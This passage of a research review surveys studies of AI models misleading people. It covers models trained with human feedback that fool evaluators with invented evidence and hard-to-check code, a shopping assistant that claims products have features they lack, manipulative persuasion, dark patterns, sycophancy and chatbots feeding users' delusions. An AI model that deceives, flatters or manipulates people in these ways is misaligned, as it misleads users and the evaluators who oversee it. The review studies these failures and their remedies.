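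Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known experiment on the subject, described in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small models on two tasks. In one, the model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem. They tried two reward models for the question task, one trained on judgments of that task and one on general preferences from a public website where users compare chatbots. They rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests, which imitated how human evaluators check code.

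They then asked people to judge 250 items per task from the models before and after training. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per question, and ten students who knew Python had ten minutes per program. Participants earned more money for correct judgments.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted, before and after |
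|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but the answers hardly became more correct. With the task-specific reward, evaluators choosing between two options were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance. Both versions of the question-answering model made up evidence, but the trained version's was more convincing, and one evaluator found its invented economic statistics persuasive. The trained programming model wrote code that was hard to read, and its incorrect programs passed the few tests that evaluators ran.

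These numbers now need a major caveat. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report major bugs in the code, which in their view made the training unrealistic and very prone to this kind of failure. For example, the code cut off some inputs, so the model didn't see all the material it needed to answer correctly and could learn little except how to persuade. They reran one of the three set-ups, the questions with the general reward, using a newer model and corrected code. Training then seemed to make the answers more accurate, and the evidence of misleading disappeared.

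Chandna and colleagues do not dispute the general claim that optimizing for human feedback gives a model an incentive to mislead. They also reran only one set-up, so the other two results are in doubt but not refuted. But people can no longer rely on the experiment as heavily as they have, and it does not show that ordinary training makes models a quarter more misleading.

Some support for the mechanism comes from a different task. Liang and colleagues tested a shopping assistant based on the small model Llama-3-8b, before and after training it for users' immediate satisfaction. The user wanted a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. Only the assistant could see the product list, which showed that the cheapest product had the feature, showed that it didn't, or had no information about the feature.

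| What the product list showed | Assistant claimed the feature was present, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Feature not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The second row is fabrication. The third is closer to deception, since the assistant contradicts information available to it. According to Liang and colleagues, the model's internal estimates still tracked the facts fairly well, but its claims no longer followed those estimates.

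This result is cleaner than Wen and colleagues', but it comes from an old, small model, and another language model simulated the satisfied customers during training. The shopper also had no way to check anything before buying, so the set-up tests what happens when raters can't verify what they are told.

### How persuasive the systems are

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared how persuasive AI models and several groups of people were across 18,978 written conversations.

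In the main experiments, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a British policy proposal, discussed it with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers didn't tell them whether they were talking to a person or a machine. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

Ordinary people recruited online shifted their partners' views by 4.7 points more than the control conversation did. The figure was 7.2 points for the best performers from a persuasion tournament, 6.9 for professional canvassers and 8.3 for elite competitive debaters. The debaters, who included four world champions, had helped choose the topics, spent about eight paid hours on research and could win £1,000. The AI models still shifted views by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

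Hackenburg and colleagues then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. This improved their results by one point, which could easily be chance. But when the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' message length and typing speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

So the advantage seems to come largely from volume. The unrestricted AI wrote 294 words per message, compared with the debaters' 54, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 12 when it was restricted. Across 13 groups of conversations, the number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims explained only 75%. Thirteen groups is a small sample, and a correlation can't prove that extra claims persuade people, but other results suggest the same. Participants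 were largely unable to tell which claims were wrong. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether participants felt their partner had made things up.

The AI also persuaded people to donate small amounts of money. Participants had a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Compared with the control conversation, the AI increased giving by 21.3 pence per person, while canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for years increased it by 6.6 pence.

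Most of the change in opinion didn't last. The researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared.

Testing the argument about accumulating harm requires this sort of follow-up, and the result is somewhat reassuring. It can't settle the matter, because one later measurement doesn't show how quickly the effect faded, and Hackenburg and colleagues haven't tested whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate.

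### Tests for manipulation

Persuasion experiments measure how much a persuader influences people, but not whether the persuader's methods are fair. Akbulut and colleagues tried to measure both, using Google's Gemini 3 Pro and 10,101 participants in the United Kingdom, the United States and India.

Participants faced a choice about public policy, investments or health supplements. A third of them read cards that favoured one side. The others discussed the choice with the model, which had a hidden goal of steering them towards one option. For half of these participants, the researchers instructed the model to use specific manipulative techniques, and for the rest they gave it the same kind of goal but instructed it not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation. Afterwards, participants could act on their choice, for example by signing a petition or staking some of their bonus. The funds,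 supplements and charities were fictitious, and the researchers explained this at the end.

Another language model checked the model's replies about public policy for eight manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency. At least one appeared in 30.3% of replies when the instructions called for manipulation, and in 8.8% when the model was given a goal to reach but not told to manipulate.

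The extra manipulation made little difference. On public policy, both versions of the model changed more minds than the cards did, but the openly manipulative version changed no more than the other. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in people's beliefs, while maligning others and sowing doubt were associated with more. These are correlations, and the model may have used guilt mainly on people who were already resisting.

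Results varied a good deal by topic and country. The model was most effective on investments and least effective on health, where the version without manipulative instructions strengthened people's existing views less than the cards did. Participants in India differed from the other two groups on almost every measure. A developer that tested only Americans on politics would therefore learn little about how its model might sell investments in India.

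Some of the model's advantage over cards may be legitimate, because the model can answer questions. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge this by calling their measure "persuasive efficacy" rather than manipulative efficacy. The comparison between the two sets of instructions is more informative about manipulation, and that difference was usually small.

Trials with thousands of people are too slow and expensive to repeat for every new model. A cheaper approach is to give the model prompts and look for suspicious behaviour in its replies. Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *DarkBench*, did this for dark patterns, the design tricks that push users into things they didn't mean to do, such as a subscription that is hard to cancel. Their benchmark has 660 prompts in six categories:

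- brand bias, such as ranking the developer's own chatbot first
- user retention, or posing as the user's friend
- sycophancy, or reinforcing what the user already thinks
- anthropomorphization, or claiming to be a person or to have feelings
- harmful generation, such as writing misinformation
- sneaking, or changing the meaning of a text when asked only to summarize or rephrase it

Kran and colleagues tested 14 language models, all from 2024 or earlier, and used three of them to judge the replies. They found signs of favouritism, as Google's Gemini rated brand bias in its own family of models more leniently than the other two judges did. On average, 48% of replies contained the pattern being tested for, with individual models ranging from 30% to 61%. Sneaking was the most common pattern, at 79%, and sycophancy the least, at 13%. Developers have since replaced those models several times,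 so the scores don't describe current products.

The prompts were also written to provoke the behaviour, so the 48% figure doesn't measure how often users met it in ordinary conversations. The scores don't explain why a model behaves as it does, either. Kran and colleagues write that some models are "explicitly designed to favor their developers' products", but a model could learn to do this from its training data without anyone intending it. The overall score combines sneaking with a willingness to write misinformation on request, which is a different problem, so the separate category scores are more useful than the average.

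### Why persuasive power does not show harm

Akbulut and colleagues distinguish two kinds of harm from manipulation. *Process harm* is the wrong done to someone's ability to decide for themselves, and it occurs even if the attempt fails. *Outcome harm* occurs if the attempt succeeds and the person is worse off. If harm means a setback to someone's interests, process harm can count, because people have an interest in making up their own minds. But on that definition, "hazard" seems a better word for a failed attempt that the person never notices.

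Either harm can occur without the other. A chatbot might terrify the man with high blood pressure into taking his tablets by inventing a story about a patient who died. That would be a process harm with a good outcome. If the chatbot instead gives the saver an honest and complete account of the fund, and she invests and loses money, she is worse off but has not been manipulated.

A persuasion score can't distinguish between these cases. In the donation experiment, the AI persuaded participants to give money to a children's charity by describing what donations achieve, and it is hard to see who was harmed. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that AI persuasion could leave people better informed, and that cheap persuasion might help small campaigns compete with rich ones. They also say that AI persuasion should be compared with whatever it displaces. Much political advertising is already selective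 or misleading, so a fairly accurate chatbot might be an improvement.

Greater persuasive power does increase the potential harm, though. If people can't tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, their scepticism won't protect them, and the accuracy of what they come to believe depends on whoever builds and instructs the system. A system's influence also depends on whether people talk to it. Outside a paid study, few people may want to spend 14 minutes discussing policy with a stranger's chatbot, but people may well spend that long with the one they already use.

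### Judging answers after the outcome

If raters judge too early, one remedy is to let them judge later. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried this with simulated outcomes in *RLHS*, the experiment that produced the shopping assistant.

Their argument is easiest to see in the television example. Count a suitable purchase at the best price as 1, an unsuitable purchase as −1 and no purchase as 0. If *q* is the probability that a television has 8K resolution, the expected value of buying it is

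*V* = *q* × 1 + (1 − *q*) × (−1) = 2*q* − 1

In ordinary feedback, *q* is whatever the shopper believes when the conversation ends. Suppose no television in the shop has 8K. If the chatbot says one does, the shopper might be 95% sure of it, and *V* appears to be 0.90. If the chatbot tells the truth, she buys nothing and *V* is 0, so training on her immediate reaction rewards the lie.

Hindsight feedback takes *q* from a simulation of what happens next. In the simulation, the television arrives without 8K, so *q* is 0 and *V* is −1, and the truthful answer scores higher. The simulation can be imperfect, but it must be independent of what the chatbot told the shopper, so that the chatbot gains nothing by distorting her expectations.

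The researchers trained one model each way and tested them on 200 people, who asked about products in ten shopping scenarios and chose whether to buy.

| Measure | Immediate feedback | Hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual value to the shopper (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
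| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company might never notice the problem because, as the first row shows, customers liked both assistants equally at the time. The second model also did somewhat better on general tests of truthfulness, although its extra training had covered only shopping.

Liang and colleagues' simulation had a much easier task than Sun and colleagues' simulation of social consequences, described earlier. It only had to look up whether a television had a feature, not guess at long chains of events. The fund would be a harder test, because in a simulated future where it happens to grow, the saver is delighted and training rewards the chatbot for hiding the 38% loss. To prevent this, developers could average over many simulated futures or show the evaluator what the chatbot left out. Liang and colleagues tried a version that gave the evaluator all the facts, but they accept that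 longer and more complicated situations will need a more adaptable method.

### Honesty and stated confidence

Hindsight feedback rewards honesty indirectly, whereas honesty training would directly reward the model when its claims match its own best estimates. The shopping results are somewhat encouraging for this approach, because the model still had the relevant information and had merely stopped reporting it. Honesty training could reduce fabrication and deception but not the honest error, since a model whose best estimate comes from an out-of-date record is already being honest when it reports that estimate.

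Misleading output is also hard to detect. A probe is a small program that reads a model's internal activity and tries to detect when the model is producing something false. Wen and colleagues tested a probing method that had been almost perfect at detecting a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on the models they had trained themselves. Their training had bugs, so the result may not hold for probes in general, but it is a reason to test any lie detector on models that nobody trained to lie. Asking a model to reason step by step before answering doesn't solve the problem either, and it increased paltering and empty rhetoric in the older models that Liang and colleagues tested.

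Another approach is to have the model state how sure it is. A model is calibrated if about 70% of the claims it makes with 70% confidence are true, and likewise at other confidence levels. Whether it learns to do this depends on how developers score it. Scoring can reward overconfidence, as did the payments that Wen and colleagues offered their human programmers. A correct judgment made with 100% confidence earned $9 and a wrong one $1. At 75% confidence the payments were $4 and $2, and an answer of "unsure" earned $2. Someone who is 60% sure would expect $5.80 from claiming certainty (0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 1), $3.20 from claiming 75% and $2 from answering "unsure". A model trained on such a scheme would learn to overstate its confidence. The researchers wanted to discourage noncommittal answers, and they warn readers not to treat the programmers' answers as true probabilities.

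A better rule sets the penalty at (*c* − *x*)², where *c* is the stated confidence and *x* is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it isn't. Someone who is 60% sure has an expected penalty of 0.40 if they claim certainty and 0.24 if they say 60%, which is the lowest they can get. Statisticians call this a proper scoring rule.

Calibration would help the saver who was given a made-up charge, because "I think it's about 1%, but I'm not at all sure" would prompt her to look it up. It wouldn't help with the selective answer, because the fund really has grown by 9% a year and the chatbot can be completely and justifiably confident when it says so.

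### What European law forbids

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans some manipulative uses of AI. Akbulut and colleagues summarize the ban as covering subliminal techniques and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities, but only where these cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Kran and colleagues describe it as also covering techniques that deceive people into decisions and impair their free choice.

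The manipulative answer to the saver could plausibly meet these conditions. If she invested £30,000 and the fund repeated its worst year, she would have £18,600 left, and £17,670 after the withdrawal charge. The same appeal to guilt in an advertisement for a £3 supplement probably wouldn't meet them. A regulator wouldn't have to wait for the saver to lose the money, because the harm need only be likely.

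The threshold excludes manipulation that fails or does little damage, which is why Akbulut and colleagues chose to measure process harm as well. They also note that small harms to individuals might add up to a large harm to society, and a test for significant harm to each person could miss that.

Evidence that meets the legal standard is also hard to gather. Akbulut and colleagues kept the stakes in their experiments low because causing participants real harm would be unethical. An experiment can show that a model uses guilt and that people then risk a £1 bonus on its advice, but a regulator would need other grounds to conclude that the same behaviour is likely to make someone lose her home.

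## Sycophancy and false beliefs that grow over many conversations

The investment company's chatbot gave the saver a new belief, but a chatbot can also mislead people by agreeing with what they already think. Suppose a man half suspects that his brother is trying to cut him out of their mother's will. If he tells a chatbot and it replies that his instincts are probably right, he may well feel surer even though he has learned nothing about his brother.

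### When agreement is sycophantic

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interest. A chatbot can be polite without being sycophantic, for example by courteously telling a man who suspects his brother of wrongdoing that he has no evidence. It can also offer emotional support by saying "It must be painful to suspect your own brother", which acknowledges the man's feelings without taking a position on what the brother did. Sometimes agreement is justified, for example if the man has found a forged signature on a will.

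One way to tell them apart is to change who is asking and keep the facts the same. If the brother described the same events and the chatbot also told him he was in the right, its answer depended on the user and not on the events.

Testers can also push back on an answer and see whether the model abandons it. *SycEval*, a test used in *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), calls a change "regressive" if the model drops a correct answer for a wrong one, and "progressive" if it goes from wrong to right. A progressive change is welcome if the tester gave a good reason, but if the tester merely objected, the model gave in and happened to end up with the right answer.

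Most early tests checked whether models agreed with explicit claims, such as that Nice is the capital of France. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues studied what they call social sycophancy, in which a model affirms the user's actions, perspectives or self-image. For example, when someone writes "I think I did something wrong" and the chatbot answers "You did what's right for you", the reply contradicts the user's statement but is still sycophantic because it affirms their actions.

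### How training rewards agreement

Reinforcement learning from human feedback can encourage sycophancy, because people often like to hear that they are right. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (Wang, Zou and Wu, 2026) cites earlier research in which both human raters and preference models sometimes rated convincing agreement above a correct answer.

The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI finished rolling out in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users and also ended up "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". By Sunday 27 April the company had noticed a problem, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

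The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI thinks that each change looked beneficial by itself, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main reward signal and 0.5 on users' thumbs-up/down ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the ratings count for 20% of the total reward, the honest answer wins by 0.74 to 0.66. If they count for 40%, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68. A fairly small change in how much the ratings count can therefore shift the model from honesty to flattery, even though neither signal has changed.

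OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. Its automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and trusted the users' reaction, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered direct harms by malicious users, but this update harmed people who had asked for nothing dangerous.

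OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release, even when the evidence is a tester's impression and the metrics look good. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company also said it would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction when collecting feedback.

OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and it did not report retraining the model with one change removed at a time. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings probably contributed, but nobody outside the company can say how much. Preference training may also not be the only source of sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* measures sycophancy at different stages of training and, as its title suggests, disputes the usual explanation. A model could learn some of its agreeableness earlier, from the large amount of text in which people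 agree with one another.

### How often chatbots take the user's side

Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta on three sets of messages:

- 3,027 requests for advice, where the models endorsed what the user had done or planned 48% more than human advisers did
- 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, all of which the forum had judged to be in the wrong, and where the models sided with the user 51% of the time
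- 6,560 statements describing actions such as lying or forging a signature, which the models endorsed 47% of the time

In one of the Reddit posts, quoted in The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize*, someone hung rubbish on a park tree because there were no bins. The most popular human reply explained that visitors are supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the user's intention to clean up "commendable" and said it was unfortunate that the park had no bins.

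The study's headline finding is that AI affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The 49% seems to be a difference in percentage points, not a rate about one and a half times the human rate, because the chart for the advice requests shows differences from a human rate of 39%. If so, the models endorsed the user in about 87% of those requests (39 + 48).

These rates cover only replies that explicitly endorsed or rejected the user's action. Another model sorted the replies, and the researchers excluded the rest because human checkers couldn't reliably tell implicit endorsement from neutrality. For a typical model, this left 885 of the 3,027 replies to advice requests. When the researchers counted the excluded replies in different ways, the models' rates were still well above the human rate.

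The Reddit result has a different weakness. Every post came from someone the forum had judged to be in the wrong, so a model that was bad at judging disputes would also have sided with many users. Testing the model on posts from people the forum had cleared would help separate poor judgment from sycophancy. If it condemned those people as often as it excused the others, its problem would be poor judgment.

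The tests in Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint were run between March and August 2025, so most of these models are now out of date. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) has more recent figures. The company sampled a million conversations with Claude from March and April 2026, reduced them to about 639,000 by counting each user once, and found roughly 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. Another copy of Claude then judged whether the replies were sycophantic, for example by praising an idea more than it deserved or backing down when challenged.

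Claude was sycophantic in 9% of these conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Relationships made up 12% of the requests for guidance, so they accounted for about a third of the sycophantic conversations (0.12 × 0.25 ÷ 0.09). Users also pushed back more often when the subject was relationships, in 21% of conversations compared with an average of 15% elsewhere. Across all subjects, Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations where the user pushed back and in 9% of those where the user didn't.

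The 9% doesn't show that Claude is far less sycophantic than the models in the Science study, because Anthropic counted all guidance conversations, including those where there was little to agree with, while Cheng and colleagues counted only explicit verdicts. Anthropic also graded its own product with its own model, although staff checked a small sample by hand. The comparison between topics is more useful, because the same grader judged them all. It suggests that sycophancy is worst where the chatbot has only one side of the story and the user cares a lot about the answer.

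### What changes after one conversation

Cheng and colleagues also ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in the wrong in a dispute and read one AI reply that either endorsed or criticized their behaviour. In the third, they recalled a real conflict and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. Afterwards, they used seven-point scales to rate how right they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for instance by apologizing.

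| Experiment | Participants | Increase in feeling right | Decrease in willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with a warm or neutral tone | 804 | 2.04 points | 1.45 points |
| Imagined dispute, with the reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | 1.53 points | 1.03 points |
| Real conflict, with a live chat | 800 | 1.04 points | 0.49 points |

The figures compare people who got the sycophantic AI with people who got the critical one. The effects were smaller for real conflicts, perhaps because people already had firm opinions about them. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read criticism apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an endorsement.

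Participants nevertheless preferred the sycophantic version. In the live chat, they rated its answers 9% higher for quality, trusted it more, and were 13% more inclined to use it again for similar questions. If a company judges its chatbot by ratings and repeat visits, the sycophantic version will score higher on both, even though it makes people less willing to apologize.

Two obvious safeguards, a less friendly tone and a notice that the reply came from an AI, made no detectable difference to these judgments. On tone, Cinoo Lee, one of the researchers, said in ScienceAlert's *AI Is Giving You Bad Advice to Make You Feel Validated* that "it's really about what the AI tells you about your actions". People trusted a reply less when they were told it came from an AI rather than a human, but it influenced them just as much. This weakens the case for the rules on companion chatbots that rely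 on such notices.

The main weakness of the experiments is their comparison group. According to the preprint, the researchers told one version of the live chatbot to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Flattery, condemnation or both could therefore have caused the difference between the groups. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral group, and explain that people tended to read neutral replies as mild approval. The live chat also had no independent verdict on who had been at fault, so some participants may have been right to feel less guilty.

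These experiments found changes in people's beliefs, stated intentions and trust in the chatbot, but measured them straight after one reply or one conversation. They don't show that the changes lasted until the next day, or that anyone failed to apologize to a real person. The "dependence" in the title is inferred from people's stated intention to come back. The suggestion that sycophantic AI might replace friends or worsen people's judgment over the years is also an inference. The three-week experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, which found changes in how people sought advice, is better evidence about repeated use, but it is only one study.

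### How a rational user can reach a false belief

In early 2025 an accountant with no history of mental illness began using a chatbot for office tasks. Within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) open with his case and ask whether something like it could happen to a person who reasons perfectly.

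Their user is Bayesian, meaning she revises her beliefs by the rules of probability. She is unsure about a question with two possible answers, such as whether vaccines are safe. In each round she tells the chatbot which answer she currently favours. The chatbot looks at two relevant pieces of evidence and reports one of them. Some of the time it picks at random and reports honestly. The rest of the time it says whatever will best support the opinion she has just expressed. She then updates her belief before the next round. Because her opinion affects the evidence she gets, a small early lean can grow, even though the chatbot has no plan to convince her of anything.

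The man who suspects his brother can illustrate the arithmetic, with numbers that aren't from the study. He starts out 1% sure, which is odds of 1 to 99. Each time he raises the subject, the chatbot mentions one true fact, such as that the brother phoned the solicitor or visited their mother alone. He takes each fact to be twice as likely if the brother is plotting as if he isn't, and treats the facts as independent. Each one then doubles the odds, so after *n* facts his confidence is

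*P* = 2ⁿ / (2ⁿ + 99)

| Facts heard | Confidence that the brother is plotting |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 3 | 7% |
| 5 | 24% |
| 7 | 56% |
| 10 | 91% |

The facts are all true and each step of the calculation follows the rules, but he wrongly treats the facts as a fair sample. Suppose the chatbot has months of family life to choose from and could have found ten suspicious-looking facts about any brother. He would then be equally likely to hear ten such facts whether his brother was guilty or innocent, so his estimate of guilt should stay at 1%.

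Selected facts can still be useful evidence, and we can use the study's settings to calculate how much to discount them. Each fact has a 60% chance of supporting the suspicion if the suspicion is true and a 40% chance if it is false. If the chatbot picks a fact at random, a supporting fact is 1.5 times as likely when the suspicion is true (0.6 ÷ 0.4). If it instead reports a supporting fact whenever it has at least one among the two available, it will do so 84% of the time if the suspicion is true (1 − 0.4²) and 64% of the time if it is false (1 − 0.6²). A supporting fact is then only 1.31 times as likely when the suspicion is true. An opposing fact should count for more than usual, because the chatbot reports one only when neither fact supports the suspicion.

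These corrections seem small, but they add up. If the suspicion is false and the man raises it 100 times, he will typically hear about 64 supporting facts and 36 opposing ones. If he takes them at face value, his odds that the suspicion is true rise by a factor of about 85,000, but if he allows for how they were selected, the odds fall by a factor of about 130,000.

So a user who knows exactly how the chatbot selects its facts can learn the truth from it, but real users don't know this. Chandra and colleagues warned their simulated user that the chatbot might be sycophantic, but she had to estimate how often it was from the same conversation she was using to judge the question. A run of supporting facts could mean that the chatbot is flattering her, or that she is right.

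The researchers simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy. The user began each conversation undecided, and a spiral counted as "catastrophic" if she became at least 99% sure of the false answer.

- With no warning and a chatbot that could invent evidence, spirals became more common as sycophancy increased. When the chatbot was always sycophantic, half the conversations ended this way.
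- Restricting the chatbot to true facts reduced the rate but didn't bring it down to the rate for an impartial chatbot.
- Warning the user reduced spirals a great deal. They were still more common than with an impartial chatbot when between 10% and 50% of the replies were sycophantic. Above that, the flattery was so constant that she noticed it and stopped trusting the chatbot.
- With both safeguards, some risk remained. The warned user did worse with the truthful flatterer than with the one that invented things, probably because selection is harder to spot than invention.

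The risk that remains after a warning is small, and probability theory limits it. If a person starts undecided and correctly accounts for what she doesn't know about the chatbot, she can become 99% sure of something false in at most about one conversation in 99, averaged over the levels of sycophancy she thinks possible. Chandra and colleagues reply that even a very small increase in risk matters, since 0.1% of a billion users is a million people.

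The model shows that sycophancy alone can produce false certainty, without stupidity or mental illness. It can't show that this happened to the accountant. The simulated user has no friends, newspaper or other way to check her beliefs. She also never forgets, whereas most of the persuasive effect in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments had worn off months later. But the effect has little time to fade in someone who returns to the subject every night.

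The simulated user is also safer than many real ones because she is assumed to express each opinion in proportion to her confidence in it. If she were only 1% sure of something, she would mention it in about one round out of 100. Worried people don't do this. The man may think his suspicion is almost certainly wrong and still bring it up every evening because it bothers him.

Chandra and colleagues describe their ideal reasoner as an upper limit on how well humans can resist delusion. That seems too strong, because a person who ignores everything a chatbot says can't be talked into a delusion by it, although he can't learn anything from it either.

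### Conversations that ended in harm

In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied 4,761 real conversations of this kind, containing 391,562 messages. The conversations came from 19 users whose psychological harm had been reported by them or their relatives. Many of the users came through a support group, and some had already appeared in the press. About half of the logs involved new pseudoscientific theories, such as faster-than-light travel.

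The researchers defined 28 labels for user and chatbot behavior, and a language model applied them to every message. Delusional thinking appeared in 15.5% of the users' messages. The chatbots claimed or implied that they were sentient in 21.2% of their messages, and told users that the users' ideas had great significance in 37.5%. One chatbot said a user's suggestion was the kind of thing that becomes "multibillion-dollar IP".

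Moore and colleagues report that more than 80% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic. Their chart shows more than 70%, perhaps because it counts each user equally and some users wrote far more than others. Both figures need some care because one of the six behaviours counted as sycophancy is summarizing what the user said to show understanding, which good listeners also do. This behaviour appeared in 36.3% of the chatbots' messages. The labels for grand significance and for dismissing contrary evidence are closer to sycophancy as defined here.

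The most serious failures were rarer. Users expressed violent thoughts in 82 messages, which two researchers checked by hand. The chatbot encouraged these thoughts in a third of cases, according to the paper's introduction and chart, although one passage gives 17%. After 69 messages about suicide or self-harm, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in only 56.4% of cases.

The study covers a huge number of messages but only 19 people, who aren't a representative sample. They volunteered because something had gone wrong, and the researchers excluded logs with no sign of delusion, so the study can't show how common delusional spirals are. It also reveals little about newer systems because most of the conversations whose model could be identified were with GPT-4o, although the researchers found sycophancy and delusional content in the smaller share that used GPT-5.

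The study doesn't establish causation either. A chatbot's praise may have fed a user's delusion, or a user who was already deluded may have asked for praise until he got it. Both probably happened, sometimes in the same conversation. To separate the two effects, researchers would need logs from similar people who talked to chatbots just as much and came to no harm. If those chatbots were equally sycophantic, something else must explain why only some users were harmed. AI companies have such logs, and Moore and colleagues ask them to share anonymized data on borderline cases as well as confirmed ones.

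### Training, testing and prompting against sycophancy

Anthropic used its findings about relationships to train newer models. It identified how users pushed back, such as by criticizing Claude's first assessment or supplying a lot of one-sided detail, and wrote artificial conversations with the same patterns. Claude produced two replies to each conversation, and another copy of Claude graded them against Anthropic's written principles for the model.

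To test the result, the company took real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic, gave the new model the first part of each as though it had written those replies itself, and graded what it wrote next. The test is hard because models tend to stay consistent with what they have already written. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationship advice, and it also improved on other subjects.

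Anthropic says it can't attribute the improvement to the new training data, because many other things changed between the two models. Picking conversations where older versions had failed may also make the new model look slightly better than it is, since some of those failures were probably due to chance. Still, the result suggests that developers can reduce sycophancy without waiting for a completely different training method.

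Tests also need more than one turn. *SYCON-Bench*, which *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) adapts, has a user press the model over five turns. It counts the turns the model holds its position before first giving way, and the total number of times it switches. A model that holds for two turns, gives way on the third, recovers on the fourth and gives way again on the fifth scores two on the first measure and three on the second. The weakness of these measures is that a model that never changes its position gets a perfect score, even when the user has made a good argument.

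*FIGS* (2026) addresses a related problem, that a test may count ordinary kindness as sycophancy. It tested eight models, including Grok 4.6 and Kimi K3, on 390 conversations that invite sycophancy and 110 in which the user deserves sympathy. The models were often sycophantic but rarely cold. Seven of them each failed at most 5.5% of the sympathy conversations, while Grok 4.6, which had the lowest rate of sycophancy, failed 26.4%.

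In that study, 94% of the failures came after the model's first reply, so a single-turn test would have missed nearly all of them. A high percentage is partly expected, since 90% would come after the first reply if failures were spread evenly over ten replies. But 99% of the most severe failures also came later, and based on Anthropic's figures on pushback, pressure from the user is probably part of the reason.

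The researchers then gave the models a standing instruction to be factual. Sycophancy fell in all eight, which shows that a developer can reduce it without retraining the model. The models also became colder. When the researchers checked all 500 conversations for failures of warranted sympathy, these rose significantly in seven of the eight models, and about half of the new ones were severe. In a failure of this kind, a chatbot might question whether a man has a right to be upset when he has just discovered that his brother really did forge the will.

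Users can ask a chatbot for the case against their own beliefs. In Chandra and colleagues' model, the chatbot supports whichever opinion the user expresses. If the man asked for the best innocent explanation of his brother's visits, a sycophantic chatbot would look for facts to support that instead. He could then compare two selected sets of facts, which is better than having only one. This is an inference from the model, and none of these studies tested it on people. It also depends on the man wanting to be talked out of his suspicion, and the people in the most trouble may not want that.

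### Sycophancy and refusal

A sycophantic model might also comply too readily with dangerous requests. If so, reducing its sycophancy would also make it less likely to comply with them. Wang and colleagues tested this on the 2, 9 and 35 billion parameter versions of the open model Qwen3.5.

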